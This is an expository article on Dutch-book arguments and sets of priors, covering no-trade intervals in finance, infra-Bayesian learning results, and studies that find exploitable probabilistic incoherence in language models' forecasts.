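A defender of de Finetti can reply that an agent that accepts each bet isn't committed to accepting infinitely many of them together. The example of the bookie with unlimited credit supports this reply, because it shows that if every infinite series of acceptable bets had to be acceptable as a whole, even an agent with one countably additive prior would fail the test.

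But the two cases differ in how much money is at stake. In the lottery, no more than $1.50 changes hands. The bookie with unlimited credit sells an average of ten tickets in every round, without end, if H always has a probability of 0.10. This is because each round is a tenth as likely to take place as the one before and ten times as large. For a countably additive prior p, we can add up the expected values of infinitely many bets if their expected sizes have a finite total:

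if E_p|X₁| + E_p|X₂| + … is finite, then E_p(X₁ + X₂ + …) = E_p(X₁) + E_p(X₂) + …

If every bet has an expected value of zero or more under p, so does the whole series, and the agent is safe from sure loss. This requires both countable additivity and a limit on the stakes. An agent whose p is only finitely additive can face a sure loss even when the total stake is small.

### A set that leaves out the truth

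These arguments judge the agent's bets by its own priors, which may all be wrong. Suppose every prior gives an event a probability between 0.40 and 0.60 in each round, but it really happens 30 per cent of the time, independently of earlier rounds. A bookie sells the agent one ticket a round for $0.39, for 1,000 rounds. The agent's priors put its expected gain between $10 and $210. In fact it pays $390 and can expect to collect $300, so

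expected loss = 1,000 × (0.39 − 0.30) = $90,

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ $14.50.

The agent's chance of at least breaking even is less than one in a billion.

The agent never faces a sure loss, since it would gain $610 if every ticket won. The bookie doesn't need to know the true frequency, and before the results come in, neither side can tell who has the better deal. Prior-by-prior updating doesn't protect the agent, because its range stays between 0.40 and 0.60 however many tickets lose. No prior in the set allows a value outside that range.

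The agent knows that a ticket can lose, so a cautious agent might limit how many it bought. It sees no reason for a limit if its models leave out the outcomes in which it would lose. Suppose the trader with the $100 stock leaves the fall to $90 out of its models and expects a price of either $100 or $120. Buying the stock now seems to risk nothing and might earn $20 a share, so the trader will borrow to buy as many shares as it can. If the price does fall to $90, it loses $10 on each share.

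The same trader will sell a call option for $1, because it thinks that a share bought with borrowed money covers whatever the option pays. If the share falls from $100 to $90, the option pays nothing, but the trader loses $10 on the share and so $9 overall. A hedge that also covered this fall would have cost $6.67.

### Testing the set by betting against it

An agent can use the results of its bets to check whether its set is wrong. De Cooman and De Bock (2021) describe a suitable test in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, building on work by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk. In each round, a player called Forecaster, who is in the agent's position, names a range for the probability of an event, and must buy tickets at the bottom of the range and sell them at the top. A second player called Sceptic, who is in the bookie's position, chooses which of these trades to make.

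Sceptic starts with $1 and may never borrow. If Sceptic has a strategy that makes this capital grow without limit, the results count against the forecasts. Borrowing must be banned because a bookmaker with unlimited credit can get ahead however good the forecasts are.

For example, suppose that for every dollar Sceptic has, it sells the agent an eighth of a ticket at $0.40. Its capital rises by 5 per cent if the ticket loses and falls by 7.5 per cent if it wins. If the event has a probability of 0.40, the average factor is

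0.40 × 0.925 + 0.60 × 1.05 = 1,

and at higher probabilities it is less than 1. So no prior in the agent's set expects Sceptic's capital to grow. But after 1,000 rounds in which 300 tickets win, Sceptic's $1 has become 0.925³⁰⁰ × 1.05⁷⁰⁰, or about $47,000. By Markov's inequality, each prior in the set gave this at most a 1 in 47,000 chance.

De Cooman and De Bock prove in general that if the agent's average result falls short of its lower expectation by a fixed margin, a strategy of this form makes Sceptic's capital grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

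The agent can run the test itself with imaginary money. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) explains how statisticians use such games to test a whole set of distributions while data are still arriving. The method relies on Jean Ville's inequality, which implies that if some prior in the set is correct, the imaginary $1 has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching $100. The agent can therefore check after every round without raising the risk of a false alarm. At a true frequency of 30 per cent, the account typically reaches $100 after about 430 rounds, by which time the agent has lost about $39. The agent can then add priors below 0.40 to its set without exposing itself to a sure loss.

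Some mistakes don't show up in bets on single rounds. Suppose the agent has only two models, one that gives H a probability of 0.10 in every round and another that gives it 0.80, and the true probability is 0.45. The agent buys tickets at $0.10 and sells them at $0.80, so a bookie who trades with it one round at a time loses money on average.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a stricter test, in which a statistician plays a separate game against each distribution and counts only the lowest account. If the statistician bets as if H had a probability of 0.50, the account against the 0.80 model is multiplied by 0.625 when H happens and by 2.5 when it doesn't. After 100 rounds in which H happens 45 times, this account holds about $5 trillion, and the account against the 0.10 model holds even more. The paper treats these games as an interpretation and doesn't propose playing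 them, since a set may contain infinitely many distributions.

A bookie can exploit the same mistake with a longer bet. Both models make it almost impossible for H to happen between 30 and 60 times in 100 rounds, so the agent would sell, for a cent, a ticket that pays $1 if it does. The results wouldn't count against an agent whose set also allowed the probability to take any value from 0.10 to 0.80 in each round.

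### Patterns and frequencies

De Cooman and De Bock also study sequences of results on which no computable strategy (one that a computer program could carry out) gets rich against a fixed range. They prove that the share of wins in such a sequence must eventually settle within the range, although it needn't settle on a single value. The same holds for any endless selection of rounds that a program picks by looking only at earlier results.

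The second condition matters because the overall frequency can hide a pattern. Suppose a ticket wins in every second round. The frequency is 0.50, in the middle of the agent's range of 0.40 to 0.60. But a bookie who notices the pattern can sell the agent a ticket for $0.40 before each losing round and buy one for $0.60 before each winning round, making $0.40 each round. The bookie has seen the same results as the agent but has drawn a better conclusion from them. If a computable sequence has infinitely many wins and losses, a bookie who works out the pattern can exploit any fixed range except 0 to 1 in this way.

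The paper has a more encouraging result for agents with sets of priors. Some sequences pass every computable test against a fixed range of probabilities, but fail at least one against every computable forecast that is more precise. An agent facing such a sequence couldn't improve on its range by finding a single prior that it could compute.

*Randomness and imprecision* (2023) proves that some versions of the theory have a universal test, a single betting strategy whose capital grows without limit whenever any permitted strategy's does. It is mainly of theoretical interest, because the permitted strategies include some that a program can only approximate from below.

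### What a wider set costs

The range from 0 to 1 passes every test, whatever the results. Nobody can exploit an agent that admits every distribution, but such an agent rarely trades because it refuses any bet that could lose.

A smaller increase in caution can also cost the agent money. If the agent with the range 0.40 to 0.60 had lowered the bottom of its range to 0.30, it would have refused the tickets at $0.39 and avoided the $90 loss. But if the true frequency had been 0.50, it would have given up an expected gain of $110 by refusing them.

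Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, studied this reluctance to trade in an investor choosing between a safe asset and an uncertain one. The investor's beliefs are non-additive: the probabilities it gives an event and its opposite may add up to less than 1. They show that this investor neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short over a range of prices. Under standard expected utility, there is only one such price. A risk-averse investor with a single prior will still buy a little of anything with a positive expected gain, so risk aversion reduces holdings but doesn't stop trade.

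*The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang* shows that the result also holds under weaker conditions and for assets that can have negative payoffs. In a related model, *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) finds that the limits of the range depend on the asset's expected payoff and standard deviation.

### How much doubt stops trade

Aboussalah (2026), in *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading*, locates the exact point at which an investor stops trading. The investor has a reference model P₀ and takes seriously every model P whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from it,

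KL(P‖P₀) = E_P[ln(P/P₀)],

is at most some number c. The divergence measures how quickly data generated by P would reveal that P₀ was wrong, so a larger c means more doubt. The investor follows the worst-case rule in a market with one period and finitely many outcomes. Aboussalah proves that it holds no risky asset exactly when c reaches the smallest divergence of any pricing measure from P₀. The threshold is the same for every investor who prefers more money to less and dislikes risk, under mild conditions on the utility function.

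For example, suppose the reference model gives H a probability of 0.50 and tickets on H trade at $0.40. The only pricing measure gives H a probability of 0.40, so the threshold is

0.40 ln(0.40/0.50) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.50) ≈ 0.020.

The models within this distance of P₀ are those that give H a probability from 0.40 to 0.60. An investor with less doubt buys some tickets, and one with this much doubt or more buys none.

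Every position has an expected gain of zero under a pricing measure, so if the investor's set of models contains one, no position has a positive worst-case expected gain. If the set contains no pricing measure, some position has a positive expected gain under every model, and a small enough holding of it is worth the risk. This argument applies to any closed convex set of models in this market. NA(𝒫) is much weaker than requiring the set to contain a pricing measure, since the pricing measures and the priors can have the same polar events without sharing any distribution.

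Below the threshold, doubt has the same effect as greater risk aversion if the investor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. Economists give such an investor a relative risk aversion of 1, and in the standard Black–Scholes model an investor with a value of 2 holds half as much stock. Aboussalah considers an investor who takes seriously every average return within the 95 per cent confidence interval of past data. In that model, its effective risk aversion is

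τ/(τ − 1.96),

where τ is the average return above Treasury bills divided by its standard error. For the US stock market from 1926 to 2026, τ is 4.54, so the effective risk aversion is 4.54/2.58 = 1.76.

| US returns | Annual ratio of return to risk | Effective risk aversion | Stock held without doubt | Stock held with doubt | No stock if the data cover at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1926–2026 | 0.454 | 1.76 | 2.47 × wealth | 1.41 × wealth | 18.66 years |
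| 1990–2026 | 0.588 | 2.22 | 3.87 × wealth | 1.75 × wealth | 11.1 years |

The last column gives the longest record for which the confidence interval would still include a return no better than that of Treasury bills, with the ratio of return to risk held fixed. With 18.66 years of data or less, the investor in the first row couldn't rule out such a return and would hold no stock. These figures assume that returns are independent from month to month. Allowing for correlation between months raises the figure of 1.76 to 1.86, and given the uncertainty in τ, it could be anywhere from 1.43 to 4.15.

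Aboussalah's results also imply that an investor has a range of no-trade prices only under certain conditions. The table shows the prices at which the investor would neither buy nor sell a put option that pays out if the market does more than 5 per cent worse than Treasury bills over a month. The prices are percentages of the market's forward price, and the reference model is the monthly record since 1926.

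| Doubt, as a multiple of the threshold | No-trade price |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.632 |
| 0.186 | 0.613 |
| 1.5 | 0.450 to 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.395 to 0.825 |
| 3 | 0.324 to 0.930 |

An investor who still holds stock has only one such price, because a single model is the worst case for its holdings. Beyond the threshold it holds no stock, and the worst-case model for buying the option differs from the one for selling it.

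The data don't determine how much doubt an investor should have. If the investor's doubt matches a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average return, based on the century of data, it is only 0.186 of the threshold, so the investor keeps trading. But that interval covers only the average, and the true distribution of returns may differ from the reference model in other ways.

Aboussalah also gives a formula for a set that should contain the whole distribution with a probability of about 95 per cent. For the 1,203 months of data, divided into 41 ranges of returns, the formula gives a divergence of about 0.023, roughly 2.7 times the threshold. An investor with that much doubt would hold no stock even after a century of data. In simulations that kept months together in blocks to allow for dependence between them, the set contained the true distribution only 85 per cent of the time with one-year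 blocks and 75 per cent with three-year blocks.

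## What is known about AI systems that reason this way?

Researchers have designed some AI agents to hold sets of priors and to choose and update by explicit rules, so anyone can check those rules against the results on sure loss. Language models are harder to assess because they learned how to handle probabilities in training, and experimenters have to infer how they would bet from their answers.

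### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020. It addresses a problem for any agent smaller than its world. An ordinary Bayesian agent spreads its probability over a list of hypotheses, and the usual proofs that it will learn assume that the list includes the true one. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* argues that this assumption is unrealistic, because a complete description of the world would have to include the agent's own hardware and other agents at least as complex as itself.

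In one of the article's examples, an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The agent estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads so far. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that just came up, which won't appear in the next run.

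An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be incomplete. For example, it might specify that every second coin toss is fair and leave the other tosses open. It then corresponds to the set of all distributions that fit this description, and the agent applies the worst-case rule, judging each option by its lower expectation.

The agent also assigns a probability to each hypothesis and averages their worst cases, so it doesn't assume the worst about everything. Suppose it gives 95 per cent to a hypothesis about a slot machine and 5 per cent to one in which a meteor may kill it whatever it does. The meteor hypothesis has the same worst case for every action, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice.

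The article illustrates the benefit with a bet against Omega, a powerful predictor. Omega asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance that the answer is yes. A player may answer or decline, and gains $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Bob has a single prior, under which his answers have no connection with Omega's choice of question. Whichever question Omega asks, at least one answer has a probability of 1/2 or more, so Bob expects to gain at least $0.05 and plays. But Omega foresees his answers and asks a question he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so his average result is

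0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, allows for every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, her set of distributions includes one under which she expects to lose, so she declines.

Bob's loss is not strictly a Dutch book, although the article calls it one, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and Omega knows more than he does. He loses because his model leaves out how Omega chooses questions. Either player could also beat Omega by flipping a coin that Omega can't predict, since a random answer is right half the time whichever question Omega asks.

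### Keeping count of the other branches

Suppose one prior gave the evidence a probability of 0.50 and another gave it 0.01. Prior-by-prior updating conditions both and then treats them as equals. The infra-Bayesian update keeps a pair (m, b) for each prior. Here m is the part of the prior that agrees with the evidence, without rescaling, so its total is 0.50 for one prior and 0.01 for the other. The number b is what the prior expected the agent to receive if the evidence had turned out differently. The agent chooses the option f with the highest value of

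the smallest m(f) + b across all the pairs,

where m(f) is the option's payoff weighted by m. (The full rule also shifts and rescales every pair in the same way, which doesn't change the choice.) Without b, the prior with a total of 0.01 would nearly always supply the worst case, just because its numbers are small.

The coin ticket, which pays $1 if a fair coin agrees with an event X, shows the effect. The probability of X, q, is between 0.10 and 0.90. A worst-case agent that updated prior by prior bought the ticket for $0.49 and sold it for $0.11 whichever way the coin landed. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent has bought the ticket and sees heads. If it keeps the ticket, m contributes ½q, and if it sells, m contributes $0.055 (half of $0.11). The value of b is ½(1 − q) if the agent would have kept the ticket after tails and $0.055 if it would have sold. The table shows the lowest total across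 the priors, excluding the $0.49 already paid.

| What the agent would have done after tails | Keep after heads | Sell after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the ticket | $0.50 | $0.105 |
| Sell at $0.11 | $0.105 | $0.11 |

An agent that would have kept the ticket after tails also keeps it after heads, because its uncertainty about X cancels out across the two branches. But an agent that would have sold after tails does slightly better by selling after heads too. It then loses $0.38 whichever way the coin lands, so the update alone doesn't protect it.

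The agent is safe if it also chooses its whole plan before the toss, because the update then gives it no reason to abandon the best plan, which is to buy the ticket and keep it. The agent doesn't have to bind itself in advance or, as in the rectangular remedy, add priors it doesn't believe. But it has to keep track of what it would have done and received in branches that never happened.

### What these agents can learn

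Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) began a series of results on how fast such an agent can learn. In each round the agent picks an option, an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the agent sees the outcome and collects a reward. Let V be the best worst-case expected reward available to someone who already knows the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the agent's regret is

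T × V − (the agent's expected total reward).

If the regret grows no faster than √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If one of the options is to decline every bet, V is at least zero, so the agent's expected total loss also grows no faster than √T. By contrast, the agent whose range of 0.40 to 0.60 left out the true frequency lost money at a steady rate for as long as it kept betting.

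The guarantee requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but a true hypothesis may be incomplete. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of an option that always returns 0.8. The hypothesis that it returns at least 0.7 is true, but an agent relying on that hypothesis may be guaranteed only 0.7. One application they have in mind is an AI that manages investments while other traders learn from its past behaviour and try to profit at its expense.

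Their method for estimating the true hypothesis works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when those odds fall outside the hypothesis's set. Another bettor profits when the odds are too optimistic about the agent's rewards. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can own more than this total, so none can keep winning indefinitely, and the odds can't stay badly wrong for long.

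The table compares the main results. "Linear" means that linear equations define which distributions each hypothesis allows.

| Result | Setting | Regret, ignoring logarithms | Fast algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* | linear, with hypotheses described by Z numbers | grows as Z²√T | left open |
| Appel and Kosoy | the same | grows as Z√T | no |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions | grows as √(H²S³AT) | no |
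| Kosoy and Pathak | linear, with options and outcomes that form balls | grows as √T | yes |

The last row comes from *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). Its algorithm has a running time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. The algorithm needs rewards to be linear, and the flat surface of outcomes that a hypothesis allows must not be nearly tangent to the ball of possible outcomes. If it were, a small error in locating the surface could greatly change which outcomes seemed possible. Kosoy and Pathak also show that several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for them is unlikely to exist.

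A simpler version of their learner, with regret of order T^(2/3), starts with a narrow estimate of the average outcomes that the adversary can produce. For a block of rounds, it plays the option with the best worst case under this estimate. If the average outcome falls outside the estimate, the learner widens it. It never needs to learn about possibilities that the adversary doesn't use.

These guarantees don't cover a bookie who trades the same ticket before and after the agent learns something. In the bandit problems, each bet pays out before the next one begins. In the episodic problem, the agent chooses its plan for a whole episode at the start, which is how a worst-case agent avoids the loss on the coin ticket. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) finds that agents of this kind do better than ordinary reinforcement learners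 in the worst case.

### Networks and ensembles that output ranges

Some machine-learning systems produce sets of probabilities but include no rule for betting with them. A credal network is a diagram of linked variables in which each local probability is a range instead of a single number. An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and a user can treat the spread of their predictions as a range. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) infers a convex set of distributions from several training sets, because the data a system receives in use often differ from its training data. It then derives limits on prediction error that generalise the classical ones.

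A credal network and an ensemble can price the same ticket differently. An ensemble of the earlier low and high models puts the probability that the report is right between 0.68 and 0.82. A credal network that stores a separate range for each step allows every recombination of the two models' forecasts, so its range is 0.32 to 0.94.

The results on sure loss apply only if at least one probability distribution fits inside all the system's ranges. An ensemble meets this condition if each member's probabilities are coherent, because each member's distribution fits inside the ranges. A system that learns the two ends of each range separately may not meet it. For example, it could give three exclusive outcomes lower bounds that add up to more than 1.

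The system also needs a safe way to choose actions and update its beliefs. A bookie can still exploit an ensemble that acts on the plain average of its members' predictions, even though such an ensemble may look like an agent with one prior.

| Probability of | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourable report | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| H after a favourable report | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
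| H after an unfavourable report | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| H today | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

A bookie can buy a ticket on H from the system for $0.19 today and sell it back for $0.49 after the report. The system loses $0.30 whether the report is favourable or not, because it uses a plain average, which doesn't weight each model by how well it predicted the report. Under Bayes' rule, the model that predicted the report better would get nine-tenths of the weight, and the price would stay at $0.18.

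Keeping only the better predictor isn't safe either. The system would then value the ticket at $0.10 after either report, so a bookie could sell it the ticket for $0.17 today and buy it back for $0.11. If the system keeps both models, updates each one and follows the unanimity rule, neither of the bookie's plans works, because after the report the system won't buy the ticket back for more than $0.10 or sell it for less than $0.90.

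Retraining can also remove the protection against sure loss. The new ensemble might not contain a Bayesian update of any old member, so there may be no single prior that supports the bets made both before and after retraining.

### Dutch books against language models

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) point out that a sentence and its negation share a total probability of 1 with every other string, so their own probabilities usually add up to less than 1. A model that used these numbers as prices would sell a ticket paying $1 if the sentence is true and another paying $1 if it is false for less than $1 in total. However, the probability that a model will produce a sentence need not be its estimate of the probability that the sentence is true.

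In later tests, researchers ask models directly for their estimates. Daniel Paleka and colleagues developed an early method that scores a model's forecasts on related questions by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee from them.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) searched for Dutch books in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. They used ten scenarios for each of three tests. In the normalisation test, the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1. In the monotonicity test, a model forecasts six versions of an event with increasingly strict thresholds, and a stricter version should never get a higher probability than a looser one. In the extensionality test, two wordings of the same event should get the same probability. Gemini gave the following answers in separate chats.

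| Test | One question | Related question | Loss on a pair of $1 tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% | $0.23 |
| Monotonicity | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% | at least $0.20 |
| Extensionality | At least 1,000 deaths in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% | $0.07 |

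When each question had its own chat, the violation rate was above 50 per cent for almost every combination of model and test. When the related questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. Filbry and colleagues conclude that these models can apply the rules of probability but have no stable beliefs from one chat to the next. A bookie could therefore exploit them by opening a new chat for each bet. To prevent this, the researchers recommend that AI systems for scientific work keep an explicit record of their beliefs.

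The rates for separate chats may be too high. The study counts any difference between two answers, however small, and some of the pairs don't match exactly. For example, it treats Elon Musk being "removed" as chief executive of Tesla and "still" being chief executive as opposites, but he could resign. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models.

Whether a bookmaker can exploit a model over a sequence of bets also depends on how the model updates its probabilities. The same study asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results, using probabilities stated in the prompt. In one case, where the correct probability was 0.967, Gemma answered 0.643 without step-by-step reasoning and 0.967 with it.

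In a harder version, the correct answer has no simple formula. Gemini described a simulation it could not run and gave a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. When it could run code, it answered 0.266. When the researchers told it to reason without simulating, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, although their correct probabilities were about 0.16 and 0.26. An agent that used those zeros to set its betting prices would give away tickets that had a fair chance of winning.

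*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies models' choices rather than their stated probabilities. It warns that if a model's choices run in a cycle, a trading partner can use a money pump to take wealth from the person the model acts for. It also finds that models' preferences change with how the options are presented. If a model would pay a cent to swap A for B under one presentation and another cent to swap B for A under a different one, a bookie who controls the presentation can take two cents and leave the model with the A it started with. An agent that can't rank A and B, by contrast, may refuse both swaps.

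### Incoherent numbers and ranges

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.35 and its opposite 0.88, no distribution fits both numbers. This is a different fault from being undecided between priors, since many distributions fit an agent whose ranges are 0.10 to 0.80 for H and 0.20 to 0.90 for not-H. High violation rates in tests of single probabilities are therefore not evidence against sets of priors.

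A model with incoherent numbers could become safe by turning them into ranges. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit an arbitrageur can guarantee per dollar of total stakes, counting a $1 ticket as a $1 stake. For Gemini's two answers about Taiwan, the guaranteed profit is $0.23 on two tickets, or $0.115 per dollar. By linear-programming duality, this profit per dollar is also the smallest distance d such that some coherent set of probabilities is within d of every number the model gave. In this case, the probabilities 0.235 and 0.765 add up to 1, and each is 0.115 below Gemini's corresponding answer.

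Suppose the model bought tickets only at 0.115 below its stated probability and sold them only at 0.115 above it. The coherent probabilities would then lie between its buying and selling prices for every ticket, so by Walley's theorem it would be safe from sure loss in a single round.

Another approach is to train models to be coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a limit on Dutch books as a training objective for language models. Such an objective would need a wide range of questions, because a model that answered 0.50 to everything would pass all three tests that Filbry and colleagues used.

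Filbry and colleagues told each model to reply with one number, and Andrews and Sarkar's measure also starts from single probabilities. Neither method shows whether a model's own ranges would allow a sure loss. To test this, researchers could ask a model for its highest buying price and lowest selling price for bets on several related events, then check those prices with a linear programme. They would also have to offer the model actual trades, since safe ranges don't protect a model that buys or sells at prices inside them.
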